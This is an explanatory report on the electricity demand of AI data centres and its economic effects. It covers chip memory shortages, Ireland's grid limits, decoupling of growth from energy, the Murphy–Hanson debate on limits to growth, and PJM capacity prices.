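AI chips need memory that can deliver data very quickly, which manufacturers make by stacking memory chips. Each gigabyte takes three times as much silicon as a gigabyte of ordinary memory. The leading AI systems had less than 150 gigabytes of this memory in 2023 and will have more than 1,000 by 2027. Memory prices rose about tenfold between late 2024 and early 2026, while stocks fell from almost four months' supply to about three weeks'. A new chip factory takes around two years to open, so the IEA expects the shortage to last until at least the end of 2027. Until then, extra power plants would not necessarily lead to more computing.

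The Middle East conflict has affected chipmaking as well as fuel. Chipmakers use helium to cool their equipment and keep it clean, and they have no good substitute. Qatar supplied about a third of the world's helium before attacks damaged its plants. Chipmakers in Taiwan and South Korea, which make most advanced chips, had bought more than half of their helium from the Gulf. They kept production going with stored gas and other suppliers, but a longer interruption could limit how many servers companies can buy.

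The high cost of servers limits the growth of computing. An advanced AI site, including its computers, costs $40,000 to $50,000 per kilowatt, five to ten times as much as a nuclear power plant of the same capacity. A technology company could pay for a new nuclear plant and add only 10% to 20% to the cost of the site, but it would wait many years for the electricity.

The IEA estimates that its central projection requires $3.9 trillion of investment between 2026 and 2030, or $780 billion a year. The largest technology and cloud companies planned to spend $715 billion in 2026 alone, mostly on data centres. Spending would therefore need to stay near its 2026 level for electricity use to reach about 950 TWh. It could fall, because the 2026 plans would use almost all the cash these companies earn from their operations, leaving further growth dependent on lenders and shareholders. Between October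 2025 and February 2026, investors became more cautious, and the newer companies that rent out AI chips lost almost all the market value they had gained since March 2025.

Local opposition has already stopped some projects. Data Center Watch, a research group cited by the IEA, counted 20 American projects worth $98 billion that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Although that is about what the largest technology companies invested in an average quarter that year, the comparison overstates the effect, because developers would have spread the spending over several years and can often build elsewhere. In China, the country's leaders have warned against building too many data centres, and developers have cancelled many.

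### Cars and heating also need more electricity

Electricity demand is growing at least 2.5 times as fast as total energy demand, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand is set to grow strongly to 2030*. Much of that growth comes from people and companies switching from fuel to electricity. The Hormuz crisis has given governments another reason to encourage the switch, because a country can generate electricity without importing oil. Xinhua reports that 25 countries have announced new policies to encourage it since February 2026.

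Switching to electricity often lowers total energy use, because electric machines waste less. Suppose a household burns 12,000 kWh of gas a year in a boiler that turns 90% of it into heat. A heat pump, which uses electricity to draw warmth from outside air, can deliver three units of heat for each unit of electricity:

12,000 × 0.9 ÷ 3 = 3,600 kWh of electricity

The household's electricity use goes up by 3,600 kWh and its total energy use falls by 8,400 kWh. Electric cars have the same effect. If every road vehicle in 2025 had been electric, the world would have used about 8,300 TWh more electricity but about 60 EJ less final energy overall. Data centres' share of electricity would have dropped from 1.7% to 1.3%, while their share of final energy would have risen from 0.39% to 0.45%. A forecast that gives only one of these shares can therefore be misleading.

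Air conditioning is likely to add more to energy demand than computing over the next decade, and it usually raises electricity use without replacing any fuel.

AI may also raise energy use outside data centres by making economies grow faster. The OECD, a research body for mostly rich countries, modelled AI adoption that raised world GDP in 2035 by 1.3% to 3.8%. The IEA estimates that the extra activity could add 6 to 19 EJ to energy demand, compared with 4.3 EJ for data centres in the Base Case. These estimates are much less certain than those for data centres, and the IEA leaves them out of its main scenarios.

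### How earlier forecasts turned out

Huber and Mills (1999), in the *Forbes* article *Dig more coal, the PCs are coming*, claimed that the internet already used 8% of American electricity. They thought it reasonable to expect that the digital economy would need half of the country's supply within a decade. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found the internet figure about eight times too high, partly because Huber and Mills had assumed that a personal computer and its accessories drew about 1,000 watts, several times the real figure. More than 25 years later, data centres use about 5% of American electricity.

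Later forecasters made a similar mistake with data traffic. In *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (2015), Andrae and Edler expected data centres to use about 3,000 TWh in 2030, with a worst case near 8,000 TWh. Even their best case, about 1,100 TWh, is above the IEA's current projection. Traffic grew quickly, but the energy needed per unit of traffic fell faster than they had assumed.

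The IEA wrote in January 2024 that data centres, AI and cryptocurrency could use more than 1,000 TWh in 2026. This was the top of a range that started at 620 TWh, with a central estimate of just over 800 TWh, but many people repeated it as a forecast for AI. The forecast included about 160 TWh for cryptocurrency. If data centres use about 560 TWh in 2026 and cryptocurrency mining uses 150 to 200 TWh, the total will be 710 to 760 TWh, which is somewhat below the central estimate but much closer to it than to 1,000 TWh.

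Some forecasts have been too low, including the Berkeley laboratory's 2016 scenarios for American data centres. The worst overestimates came from taking a rough figure for energy per device or per gigabyte and assuming fast growth. Counting planned server shipments avoids most of that error for three or four years. It misses new uses that nobody has ordered servers for yet, so a forecast for 2035 could as easily be far too low as too high.

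### Ireland

Ireland shows how far computing's share can rise in a small country. American technology companies have their European headquarters there, the climate is cool, and undersea cables connect it to both continents. Most of the data centres are around Dublin. Ireland's Central Statistics Office publishes their consumption from actual meter readings, which few countries do:

| Year | Data centres (GWh) | Share of Ireland's metered electricity |
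|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 1,238 | 5% |
| 2020 | about 3,000 | 11% |
| 2022 | about 5,300 | 18% |
| 2023 | 6,334 | 21% |
| 2024 | 6,969 | 22% |
| 2025 | 7,663 | about 23% |

In 2023 data centres used more of the country's electricity than all its urban homes, which used 18%. Electricity use by all other customers grew by less than a tenth between 2015 and 2025, so data centres caused most of the national increase.

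In the winter of 2021, EirGrid, which runs Ireland's transmission system, repeatedly warned that the grid had little spare generation. Demand from data centres was one cause. Two large gas plants had also been out of service for months, and several companies had failed to build new plants they had promised. The state arranged for temporary generators, and Ireland avoided rolling blackouts.

In November 2021 Ireland's energy regulator told grid companies to judge each new data centre by its location, whether it could supply its own power and whether it could cut its use when asked. EirGrid then made clear that developers around Dublin should not expect new connections before 2028. Some developers turned to the gas network and planned to generate their own electricity. In 2024 the local council refused Google permission for another data centre near Dublin, partly because the grid lacked capacity.

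In December 2025 the regulator adopted a fuller policy that allows new connections again, on two conditions. A new data centre must provide generators or batteries, on its site or nearby, that can match the power requested and sell into the electricity market. It must also obtain renewable electricity from new Irish projects equal to at least 80% of its yearly use, and has six years to reach that level.

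The restrictions slowed growth without stopping it. Data centres' consumption rose by about 32% in 2022, 20% in 2023 and 10% in each of the next two years. Companies that already had connection agreements kept installing servers, so the limit on new sites took years to affect consumption.

Other users kept the electricity they already had, but the growth of data centres left little new wind power to replace gas. Irish wind farms generated about 5 TWh more in 2023 than in 2015, and data centres used about 5 TWh more. New factories and housing around Dublin also need grid capacity that data centres have reserved. Irish households already paid some of the highest electricity prices in the European Union in 2015, and they still do, in large part because the country depends on gas.

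Ireland's experience doesn't apply directly to the world, because its other demand was almost flat while its data centres' consumption grew by 20% a year for ten years. If data centres' consumption worldwide grew at that rate until 2035, it would reach about 3,000 TWh. That would be only about 8% of the world's electricity, because other demand is growing too.

### How long it would take to catch up with transport

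Road vehicles, aircraft and ships use about 115 EJ a year, and trains and pipelines bring the total for transport to about 120 EJ. Data centres use 1.75 EJ. If transport stood still and data centres grew at a constant rate, the time to catch up would be:

years = ln(120 ÷ 1.75) ÷ ln(1 + growth rate)

At 17% a year, the growth rate in 2025: 4.23 ÷ 0.157 = 27 years

At 50% a year: 4.23 ÷ 0.405 = 10 years

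The 50% figure is the recent annual growth in energy use at AI sites alone. These sites used only 0.56 EJ in 2025, so at that rate their use would take 13 years to match transport's.

Neither growth rate is likely to last that long. To catch up, data centres would have to use 120 EJ a year, or 33,300 TWh, which is more than the 28,600 TWh of electricity the world used in 2025. In the last year before catching up, data centres growing at 17% would add about 4,800 TWh, more than four times the yearly growth the IEA expects from all electricity users combined. At 50%, they would add 11,000 TWh.

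Paying for the data centres would be just as hard. If they still ran at 48% of capacity, using 33,300 TWh a year would require about 7,900 GW of capacity. At $40,000 per kilowatt, that would cost more than $300 trillion, nearly three times the world's yearly GDP, excluding the cost of replacing worn-out servers. Cheaper chips would lower that figure, and it would be easier to pay if AI made the whole economy much larger.

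Transport's energy use could also fall. If all road vehicles were electric, it would drop to about 60 EJ, and data centres growing at 17% a year would match it in 23 years instead of 27.

Computing could overtake the smaller parts of transport sooner. In the Lift-Off Case, data centres use 5.9 EJ in 2035, about half as much as ships use now. If their energy use kept growing by 10% a year, as it does in that case, it would pass what shipping uses now around 2041 and what aviation uses now around 2044.

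## Can an economy keep growing by moving energy to higher-value uses?

An economy can grow without using more energy, and rich countries as a group have done so since the mid-2000s. But moving energy from factories to data centres helps growth only under certain conditions, and the gain is usually far smaller than average value per joule suggests.

The hopeful case starts from a simple identity:

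GDP = energy used × value per joule

If energy use stands still, GDP can still grow as fast as value per joule does. That can happen because each activity needs less energy, or because activities that earn a lot from their energy expand while others shrink. The second route looks very promising in the American figures given earlier, where services produce $6.90 of value added per kilowatt-hour, and manufacturing, mining, construction and farming together produce $0.60. Suppose 100 TWh moved from those industries to services and earned the average in its new use:

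100 billion kWh × ($6.90 − $0.60) = $630 billion

Moving 1% of the energy these businesses use would in theory add $630 billion, a little over 2% of American GDP. In practice almost none of that gain would occur, because law firms and shops already have about as much energy as they want.

### A two-sector example

Imagine an economy with 100 units of energy. Makers of material goods use 90 units to produce output worth 50, and digital services use 10 units to produce output worth another 50. The government then moves 10 units of energy from goods to services. The result depends on what we assume about the extra energy:

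| Assumption | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit of energy earns its sector's average | total output of 100 | 144 |
| People need goods and services in equal amounts | 50 usable units of each | 44 of each |
| Both sectors pay the same price for energy, and only energy moves | total output of 100 | 99.8 |

In the first row, which is the optimistic case, goods fall to 80 × 50/90 = 44, services double to 100, and the sum rises to 144.

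In the second row, the physical outputs are the same, but most of the extra services are useless. Delivery software, for example, has no value without parcels to deliver. People can use only 44 units of services with their 44 units of goods, so they are worse off than before even though the services sector has doubled.

The third row is closest to an ordinary market. Say that energy costs 0.05 per unit and businesses can buy as much as they want. Its marginal value is then 0.05 in both sectors, although the averages differ ninefold. Moving one unit costs the goods sector 0.05 and gains the services sector 0.05. Moving ten units does slight harm, because the goods makers give up increasingly valuable uses and the service companies find less and less to do with the extra energy. If output follows a power law, with energy making up 9% of costs in goods and 1% in services:

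Goods: 50 × (80 ÷ 90)^0.09 = 49.47, a loss of 0.53

Services: 50 × (20 ÷ 10)^0.01 = 50.35, a gain of 0.35

To double their output, the service companies would also need twice as many programmers, computers and customers, which would have to come from elsewhere in the economy.

### When moving energy does create value

Moving energy to a new use creates value when one more unit is worth more there than in its old use. This can happen after a change in technology or demand. Suppose an invention triples what digital services can produce from the same inputs. Another unit of energy is now worth 0.15 in services and still 0.05 in goods, so service companies outbid goods makers for about 15 units, until another unit is worth the same in both. The transfer adds about 0.6 to total output, compared with the 100 that the invention added before any energy moved. The transfer would matter more in an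 industry where energy is a larger share of costs, such as AI, but most of the growth would still come from the invention.

The gain can be much larger where a queue for grid connections keeps energy from reaching a higher-value use. An AI chip rents for $1.10 to $1.80 per kilowatt-hour it uses, while a smelter does better to shut down if power costs more than about $0.13 per kilowatt-hour. If finished servers are idle for lack of power, each kilowatt-hour moved to them from the smelter adds roughly a dollar of value. Once those servers are running, using more power means buying more chips, and their cost offsets most of that gain.

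Special tariffs can also hold energy in a low-value use. A smelter with a contract for power at $0.04 per kilowatt-hour can profit from making metal even if the metal is worth only slightly more than that per kilowatt-hour after other costs. If a second company would pay $0.10, moving the power to it gains up to $0.06 per kilowatt-hour. The government can get this gain without cancelling the contract by letting the smelter resell its power, as some American smelters did in 2000 and 2001. A low tariff isn't always a distortion, since a customer with steady demand can be cheaper to supply. A special tariff for a data centre can also pull energy away from more valuable uses.

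### How far growth has separated from energy use

Economists use the word "decoupling" for GDP growth without matching growth in energy use. Decoupling is relative when energy use grows more slowly than GDP, and absolute when energy use stays level or falls while GDP grows.

World GDP has grown faster than energy use, but energy use has still risen. Since 2000, energy demand has grown by an average of 1.9% a year and GDP by 3.3%, the IEA reports, so value per joule has risen by about 1.4% a year. If energy use had stayed constant and value per joule had risen at the same rate, the world economy would have grown less than half as fast. Growth might have been even slower, because some of the improvement in value per joule came from new factories and vehicles that used additional energy.

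Rich countries have gone further. Their energy demand per person peaked in the mid-2000s and has since fallen by 15%, while GDP per person has risen by a quarter. Value per joule therefore rose by 47%:

1.25 ÷ 0.85 = 1.47

The broadest survey of the research is older and less encouraging. For *A systematic review of the evidence on decoupling of GDP, resource use, and greenhouse gas emissions*, Haberl, Wiedenhofer and colleagues (2020) screened more than 8,000 articles published up to June 2019 and kept 835. They found many cases of relative decoupling but few of lasting absolute decoupling. Statistical studies consistently find that energy use and GDP move together over long periods, but they disagree about whether energy drives growth, growth drives energy use, or both.

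Some of the studies in the review measure useful exergy, the mechanical work that energy could do by the time it reaches its final task. A kilowatt-hour of electricity contains one kilowatt-hour of exergy, but a kilowatt-hour of heat at 80°C in a room at 20°C contains only 0.17. In most of these studies, GDP had not decoupled from useful exergy over the long run. Economies had grown on less primary energy mainly because power plants, engines and furnaces wasted less of it, so useful exergy per dollar of GDP had hardly changed. If that pattern holds, an economy with a fixed energy supply has to stop growing once its machines approach their physical limits of efficiency. Haberl and colleagues report that these efficiency gains have slowed since the 1970s.

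The exergy evidence is mixed, though. One study in the review covers four countries from 1900 to 2000 and finds that useful work per dollar rose until the 1970s and then fell. Another finds that it fell in Britain from 1960. Both are consistent with industrial economies needing more work per dollar while they build factories and railways, and less as they shift to services. There are few studies of this kind, and they rely on estimates of exergy because no statistical office reports it.

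News stories about decoupling often concern carbon dioxide, which is easier to separate from growth than energy use is, because a country can replace coal with wind power and use just as much energy. Green's *92% of the global economy is decoupling emissions from growth* describes an analysis of 113 countries from 2015 to 2023. The 92% includes countries whose emissions rose, as long as their GDP rose faster. *Decoupling for ecological sustainability*, a review of 179 articles, uses a stricter test: decoupling must be global, absolute, and fast and lasting enough to protect the environment. World energy use is still rising, so it does not meet that test.

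### Efficiency, a changed mix and imports

To find out why a country's energy use per dollar fell, researchers split it into the mix of sectors and the energy intensity of each one:

energy per dollar of GDP = sum over sectors of (sector's share of GDP × sector's energy per dollar)

The American figures show how much the mix can matter. Industry, broadly defined, uses about 1.62 kWh per dollar of value added and services use 0.145. Leaving out transport and housing, industry produces about 20% of the value:

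0.20 × 1.62 + 0.80 × 0.145 = 0.44 kWh per dollar

If industry's share fell to 15% and no business became more efficient:

0.15 × 1.62 + 0.85 × 0.145 = 0.37 kWh per dollar

Energy per dollar would fall by 17%. Achieving that through efficiency alone would require every business in the country to cut its energy use by 17%.

Moreau and others, cited by Haberl and colleagues, applied this kind of calculation to 28 European Union countries from 1990 to 2014. They found that the changed mix of sectors and better efficiency contributed about equally to lower energy use. But they concluded that much of the apparent decoupling happened because Europeans had begun to import energy-intensive goods they used to make.

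A country that closes a steelworks and buys the same steel from abroad lowers its energy use per dollar. The world's energy use doesn't fall, and it rises if the foreign steelworks is less efficient. To correct for this, researchers add the energy used to make a country's imports and subtract the energy used to make its exports. Haberl and colleagues warn that the difference between the adjusted and unadjusted figures doesn't measure outsourcing alone, because it also depends on how researchers divide responsibility along a supply chain.

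Imports don't explain all of the decoupling. One study in the review, covering 18 European countries from 1995 to 2008, counted energy use where people consumed the goods and still found some relative decoupling in almost every sector of the typical country. The world as a whole has no imports, so its gain of 1.4% a year in value per joule can't come from moving factories across borders. That makes 1.4% a better guide than Europe's or America's record to what efficiency and a changing mix of economic activity can achieve together.

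### How much energy AI-driven growth would need

AI should be a favourable case for growth with little extra energy, since most of its direct gains would come in finance, software and professional services. The IEA's estimate suggests that even this growth would add a good deal to energy use.

In *AI Meets Trade*, Filippucci, Gal and colleagues at the OECD (2026) started from experiments that measured how much faster people complete tasks with AI. They estimated how many tasks in each sector AI could help with and how many firms in each country would adopt it over ten years. Their central scenario assumes that AI spreads about as fast as computers and the internet did. They then put the resulting productivity gains into a model of trade between 76 economies, in which cheaper services in one country lower costs for buyers elsewhere, and workers and capital move between sectors. In the model,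 AI raised annual growth in income per person by 0.1 to 0.95 percentage points, depending on the country.

The IEA took the resulting rise in world GDP, 1.3% to 3.8% by 2035, and ran its energy models for each major economy with the extra income added. In the models, richer households drove more and bought more goods and services, which raised world energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6%, or 6 to 19 EJ. That range runs from about what the United Kingdom uses in a year to about what Japan uses.

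The IEA's summary gives a different range, 1% to 4%, but the chapter with the calculation supports 0.9% to 2.6%. The range for GDP, 1.3% to 3.8%, rounds to 1% to 4%, so the summary may give the GDP figures by mistake.

At the top of the range, each 1% of extra GDP brings about 0.7% of extra energy demand:

2.6 ÷ 3.8 = 0.68

Value per joule would then rise by only about 1.2%, even though the growth began in sectors that use little energy, because people who earn more from software or banking spend some of that income on things that take more energy. The ratio of energy growth to GDP growth here is higher than the world's past ratio of 0.58 (1.9 ÷ 3.3), but the two aren't directly comparable because the past ratio includes decades of improving efficiency, most of which would happen with or without AI.

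Energy demand in rich countries is falling under current policies, and the strongest AI boost would be just enough to hold it level. In emerging and developing economies, the same boost would raise demand growth through 2035 from about 13% to 16%. Those economies use more than 400 EJ a year, so the difference is roughly 12 EJ. That is most of the extra demand worldwide, even though AI's direct gains are larger in rich countries.

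The 6 to 19 EJ also can't be compared directly with the electricity that data centres use. The IEA counts energy demand before losses in power plants, while the 4.3 EJ that data centres use in its Base Case for 2035 is electricity at the meter. Generating all that electricity in plants with 40% efficiency would take 10.7 EJ of fuel, near the middle of the range. AI's indirect effect on energy demand could therefore be smaller or larger than its direct one.

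The GDP figures are the least certain part of the estimate. Other forecasts listed by the IEA range from a total gain of about 1% over ten years, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to growth of 18% a year if AI can match people at every task. The IEA's table of experiments also misreports a 2025 trial by the research group METR, listing programmers as 19% faster with AI when they took 19% longer. This error doesn't necessarily affect the result, which comes from the OECD's model, not the table. The IEA expects energy policy and technology to affect demand far more than any growth caused by AI will.

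### Murphy's objection

Tom Murphy, a physicist at the University of California, San Diego, has made the best-known argument that growth can't continue indefinitely on a fixed energy supply. He set it out as a dinner conversation with an unnamed economist in *Exponential Economist Meets Finite Physicist* (2012), and more formally in *Limits to economic growth* (2022).

Murphy first argues that energy use has to level off. It has long grown by 2% to 3% a year, and growth of 2.3% a year means a tenfold increase every century. Nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat, which the Earth can shed only by radiating it into space. At 2.3% a year, waste heat alone would bring the planet's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years, whatever the source of the energy. Murphy uses this calculation to show that the growth must end, but he expects energy use to peak much sooner,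 perhaps within decades, as fossil fuels run down.

For the second step, suppose that half of the economy depends on physical resources when their use stops growing, and that total output still rises tenfold each century. The physical half can't grow, so its share falls to 5% after 100 years and 0.5% after 200. People would spend almost none of their income on food, energy and materials, even though they couldn't live without them.

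Murphy thinks this is absurd. If energy became that cheap, he argues, one person could buy all of it and raise the price. Because everyone needs energy and the supply is limited, its price must settle at some minimum share of income. Once energy reaches that share, the rest of the economy can't grow either. The room for growth is then easy to calculate:

greatest possible growth = starting share ÷ minimum share

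In the dinner conversation, energy starts at 10% of GDP and the economist accepts a minimum of 1%. This allows tenfold growth, which would take a century at 2.3% a year. In the later article, Murphy gives an example in which physical activities never fall below 25% of the economy. If they started at 50%, output could only double, which would take about 30 years.

The economist in the conversation suggests that people might live in virtual mansions and visit a virtual Paris from home. Murphy replies that they would still have to eat and would need a computer to run the simulation. The supercomputer at his university drew about 5 megawatts, roughly 50,000 times the power a human body uses. Chips have improved a great deal since he wrote that, but simulating Paris would still take some energy for each visitor.

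### What economists reply

The main reply is that energy doesn't have to become cheap. In *Murphy on Growth Limits*, the economist Robin Hanson uses a standard formula for how people benefit from energy, E, and everything else, N:

U = E^a × N^(1−a)

In a competitive market, energy's share of spending under this formula is a, however large N becomes. If a is 0.1 and everything else grows by 2.3% a year, total benefit grows by about 2.1% a year with no extra energy. The price of each joule rises just as fast, so energy stays at 10% of spending. This growth is real because people have more of everything except energy. Murphy calls such a price rise inflation without real growth, but inflation means paying more for the same things.

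Hanson's formula assumes that other things can take the place of energy fairly easily. A more general version includes the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily buyers replace energy with something else when its price rises. The table starts with energy at 10% of spending, holds its quantity fixed and increases everything else:

| Everything else grows | Substitution is hard (0.5) | Hanson's formula (1) | Substitution is easy (2) |
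|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | output 5.3 times, energy 53% of spending | 7.9 times, 10% | 8.7 times, 3% |
| 100 times | 9.2 times, 92% | 63 times, 10% | 83 times, 1% |
| Without limit | at most 10 times, approaching 100% | no limit, 10% | no limit, approaching 0% |

Growth does stop in the column where substitution is hard, so Murphy's conclusion can be right. But it stops because energy becomes so expensive that it takes up nearly all of people's spending, whereas in his argument energy's share of spending vanishes. That share does vanish in the last column, but growth continues there.

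The argument that one person could buy up all the energy if it were cheap fails for a related reason. The low price applies to the last unit sold. A buyer trying to get the whole supply would push up the price with every purchase and run out of money long before owning all of it.

The evidence on how easily people can substitute for energy is mixed and depends on how long they have to adjust. When oil prices jumped in the 1970s, Americans' spending on energy rose from about 8% of GDP in 1970 to about 13% in 1981, as we would expect if substitution is hard. By the late 1990s it had fallen to about 6%, partly because oil was cheaper and partly because people had bought smaller cars and insulated their homes. Haberl and colleagues cite the economist David Stern, who concluded that scarce energy strongly constrains growth. His conclusion is more consistent with substitution being hard than with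 it being easy.

Even in the first column, better efficiency raises the limit. If every device did twice as much with each joule, output could reach 20 times its starting level instead of 10. Efficiency can keep improving for much longer in some uses than in others. Electric motors are already 80% to 90% efficient, Murphy notes, and the best LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical limit for white light. Computer chips may become another 200 times more efficient, but the energy needed to heat a litre of water can't fall by that much.

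Hanson also rejects Murphy's claim that growth must fail if some people refuse to live virtually. If a fixed fraction of people became better off at an exponential rate, the average would rise exponentially too. He agrees that growth can't go on forever, but his reason is that better designs bring smaller and smaller benefits. Improvement of 4% a year makes things a billion times better after 529 years. If that were a real gain in well-being, a person should give up a good virtual world for a one-in-two-billion chance of the version from 529 years later, even if losing meant a world half as good as the one they gave up. Hanson doubts that people could ever care that much about better entertainment.

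For his part, Murphy later accepted that life could keep improving with fixed energy use, through better knowledge or better cooking, and that this would be a form of economic growth, though he would rather call it development. He doubts it could continue at 2% a year. Statisticians try to adjust GDP for quality, so official figures would count at least some of this development as growth. The remaining dispute is mostly about how fast growth can continue over centuries, which has little bearing on whether data centres should get more power in the next ten years.

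### The slowest essential sector

Over shorter periods, growth may depend less on the total amount of energy than on whichever necessary activity improves most slowly. In the two-sector example, a unit of goods takes 1.8 units of energy and a unit of services takes 0.2. If people need them in equal amounts, 100 units of energy provide 50 of each. Now suppose that engineers make computing so efficient that it needs no energy at all:

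100 ÷ 1.8 = 55.6

People get only 11% more of each. Reducing the energy needed for material goods by 11%, from 1.8 to 1.6, would have the same effect. In an economy like this one, making cement kilns more efficient can increase what people get by more than a major advance in chip design would.

The economist William Baumol described a similar effect for labour in 1967. A factory worker today makes far more in an hour than one did a century ago, but a nurse can wash and dress only about as many patients as before. Hospitals still have to raise nurses' pay, or the nurses will leave for better-paid jobs, so nursing becomes more expensive compared with manufactured goods. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defines this effect, known as Baumol's cost disease, as the tendency of sectors with slow productivity growth to take up a rising share of the economy.

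Suppose that 100 workers divide their time between software and nursing, that each can produce one unit of either, and that people want equal amounts of both:

| Output per software worker | Software workers | Nurses | Units of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 9 | 91 | 91 |
| 100 | 1 | 99 | 99 |

However productive software becomes, output can't quite double. Nearly everyone ends up in nursing, the sector that hasn't improved.

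Cost disease, the rise in the price of services such as nursing and teaching relative to factory goods, also complicates the case for moving energy to high-value uses. These services use little energy, so they have a high value per joule, but some of that value comes only from their higher prices. A country can spend more on nursing, and get more dollars per joule, without any patient receiving more care. Official real GDP figures remove price changes over time, but a comparison of sectors in one year's dollars does not.

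Economists now use Baumol's reasoning to ask how much growth AI could bring. If AI speeds up some tasks greatly and others hardly at all, the slow tasks become a growing share of costs and "eventually govern aggregate progress", according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) summarises several models with the same result. In one, by Aghion and colleagues, AI could in principle replace people in producing ideas and make growth accelerate without limit, but sectors that are hard to improve keep growth bounded. In another, by Jones and Tonetti, growth slows because tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution below 1, as in the first column of the energy table.

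*Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model by Davidson and colleagues in which, by contrast, growth can accelerate without limit despite bottlenecks if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The disagreement is therefore partly about facts that nobody knows yet, such as how soon machines will be able to do the slowest jobs.

Many of those jobs are physical. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) uses the economist Pascual Restrepo's definition of a bottleneck. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when the amount of that task done, or the value of doing slightly more of it, also grows without limit. The paper assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks and works out what would follow, so it isn't evidence that they are. Energy in Hanson's formula also fits this definition, because a joule becomes more and more valuable as everything else grows.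 A bottleneck in this sense becomes scarce and expensive, but it doesn't always stop growth.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that things would be very different if AI and dexterous robots could replace almost all skilled human labour. Robot nurses and builders would remove the limit in the table above. But they would also run on electricity and work with steel and cement, so if the energy supply were fixed, growth would depend on how quickly manufacturers could reduce the energy used to make each tonne of these materials.

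## Who gains and who loses when energy goes to the highest bidder?

When data centres bid up the price of electricity, the owners of existing power plants gain, and households on the same grid pay more for power they were already using. But a big new customer can also lower other people's bills if the grid has room for it, and both effects have occurred in the United States.

### How one new customer changes everyone's bill

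Extra demand brings costlier power plants into use, which raises the wholesale price. The grid operator may also have to pay for more reserve plants, and the local utility for new lines. But much of a utility's spending goes on wires and buildings that cost the same however much power it sells, so higher sales mean a smaller charge per kilowatt-hour.

Suppose a utility has fixed costs of $1 billion a year, sells 10 TWh, and spends 4 cents per kilowatt-hour on fuel and other running costs. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh:

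Before: $1,000 million ÷ 10 TWh + 4 cents = 14 cents per kWh

No new equipment needed: $1,000 million ÷ 12 TWh + 4 cents = 12.3 cents

New equipment costing $400 million a year: $1,400 million ÷ 12 TWh + 4 cents = 15.7 cents

The price stays at 14 cents if the new equipment costs $200 million a year, because serving the data centre then costs 14 cents per kWh, the same as the old average. The American Public Power Association reports that EPRI has likewise concluded that new demand in general lowers average prices when serving it costs less than the current average.

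### Capacity prices in PJM and Texas

PJM, the eastern grid operator, pays power plants to be available in the busiest hours, on top of what they earn from selling energy. It forecasts peak demand up to three years ahead, adds a reserve, and holds an auction. Every plant it chooses gets the same price. Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, who investigated the market for New Jersey's utility regulator, give the results in *An Investigation of PJM’s Capacity Market* (2026):

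| Year, starting in June | Price per megawatt-day |
|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $28.92 |
| 2025/26 | $269.92 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 (capped) |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 (capped) |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 (capped) |

In its latest capacity auction, PJM bought 138,318 MW for $16.4 billion (PJM, 2026). Only 525 MW came from new plants or upgrades to old ones, so nearly all the money will go to existing capacity. The total overstates what customers will pay, because some utilities own plants or have long-term contracts that shield them from the auction price.

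For a household without that protection, Mahesh, Eliahou Ontiveros and Pandey work out the effect in *Are AI Datacenters Increasing Electric Bills for American Households* (2026). They assume that it uses 880 kWh a month and that its average use is 40% of its peak. At the latest price:

$325 ÷ 24 hours ÷ 0.4 = $34 per MWh, or 3.4 cents per kWh

880 kWh × 3.4 cents = about $30 a month

At the 2024/25 price, the same household would have paid less than $3. The first price jump reached customers in June 2025, and average bills in New Jersey rose by 17% to 20% that year.

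Monitoring Analytics, PJM's independent market monitor, estimated how much data centres added to the cost of the 2025/26 capacity auction. Without them, peak demand would have been 7,927 MW lower, about 6% of the capacity PJM buys, and the auction would have cost $9.33 billion, or 64%, less. The effect is so large because every plant gets the higher price. Leaving out only the data centres that PJM expected but that were not yet running would have saved $7.74 billion.

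The monitor attributes 38% of the latest auction's cost to data centres, and 46% of the $63.6 billion total for the last four auctions, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). For the household above, 38% would be about $11 a month.

Price caps have prevented larger increases. Without one, the latest price would have been $555, according to Modo Energy's *PJM's 2028/29 capacity auction*. But a cap doesn't add capacity, and PJM still fell 6,831 MW short of its reliability target.

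Texas, which has no capacity auction, has attracted a similar wave of data centres without such a jump. A power plant there earns money only when it sells energy or related services. The energy price is usually $10 to $50 per megawatt-hour but can reach $5,000 when supplies are tight. Mahesh and colleagues, whose firm SemiAnalysis sells research on the data centre industry, blame PJM's market design for the difference. A forecasting error in PJM can cost customers billions of dollars, and PJM lowered its data centre forecasts in both 2024 and 2025.

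That is only part of the explanation. Lahvis and colleagues found that permits, a lack of sites and equipment shortages keep developers from building plants in PJM even when prices are high. Texas can build faster, partly because its grid covers one state. Its customers also face a different risk. During a winter storm in February 2021, wholesale prices stayed for days near the limit at the time, $9,000 per MWh. Prices for future deliveries of energy, excluding capacity, rose by similar amounts in both markets in the year before March 2026, by 11% to 17% in Texas and 12% to 20% in PJM.

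### Have data centres raised bills elsewhere?

American electricity prices roughly kept pace with inflation from 2019 to 2024, but household prices rose more than twice as fast as inflation in 2025. These figures come from *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States* (2026), a Columbia University evidence review by Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Guevara, partly funded by Google's charitable arm. The main causes they identify are spending on old or storm-damaged grids, swings in gas prices, and state policies. States where demand grew faster between 2019 and 2024 generally had smaller price increases, and inflation-adjusted prices fell in some of them.

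That pattern doesn't prove that growth lowered prices, because companies like to build data centres where power is already cheap and plentiful. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill* (Watten, 2026), a brief on an EPRI working paper, describes an attempt to get round this problem. The researchers needed something that affects where data centres are built but has no other effect on today's electricity prices, and they chose the American government's 1947 plan for a national motorway network. Data centres tend to cluster along those routes, probably because fibre-optic cables follow them. The researchers then compared prices using only the differences in data centre capacity that could be predicted from the 1947 plan, and adjusted for population and economic activity.

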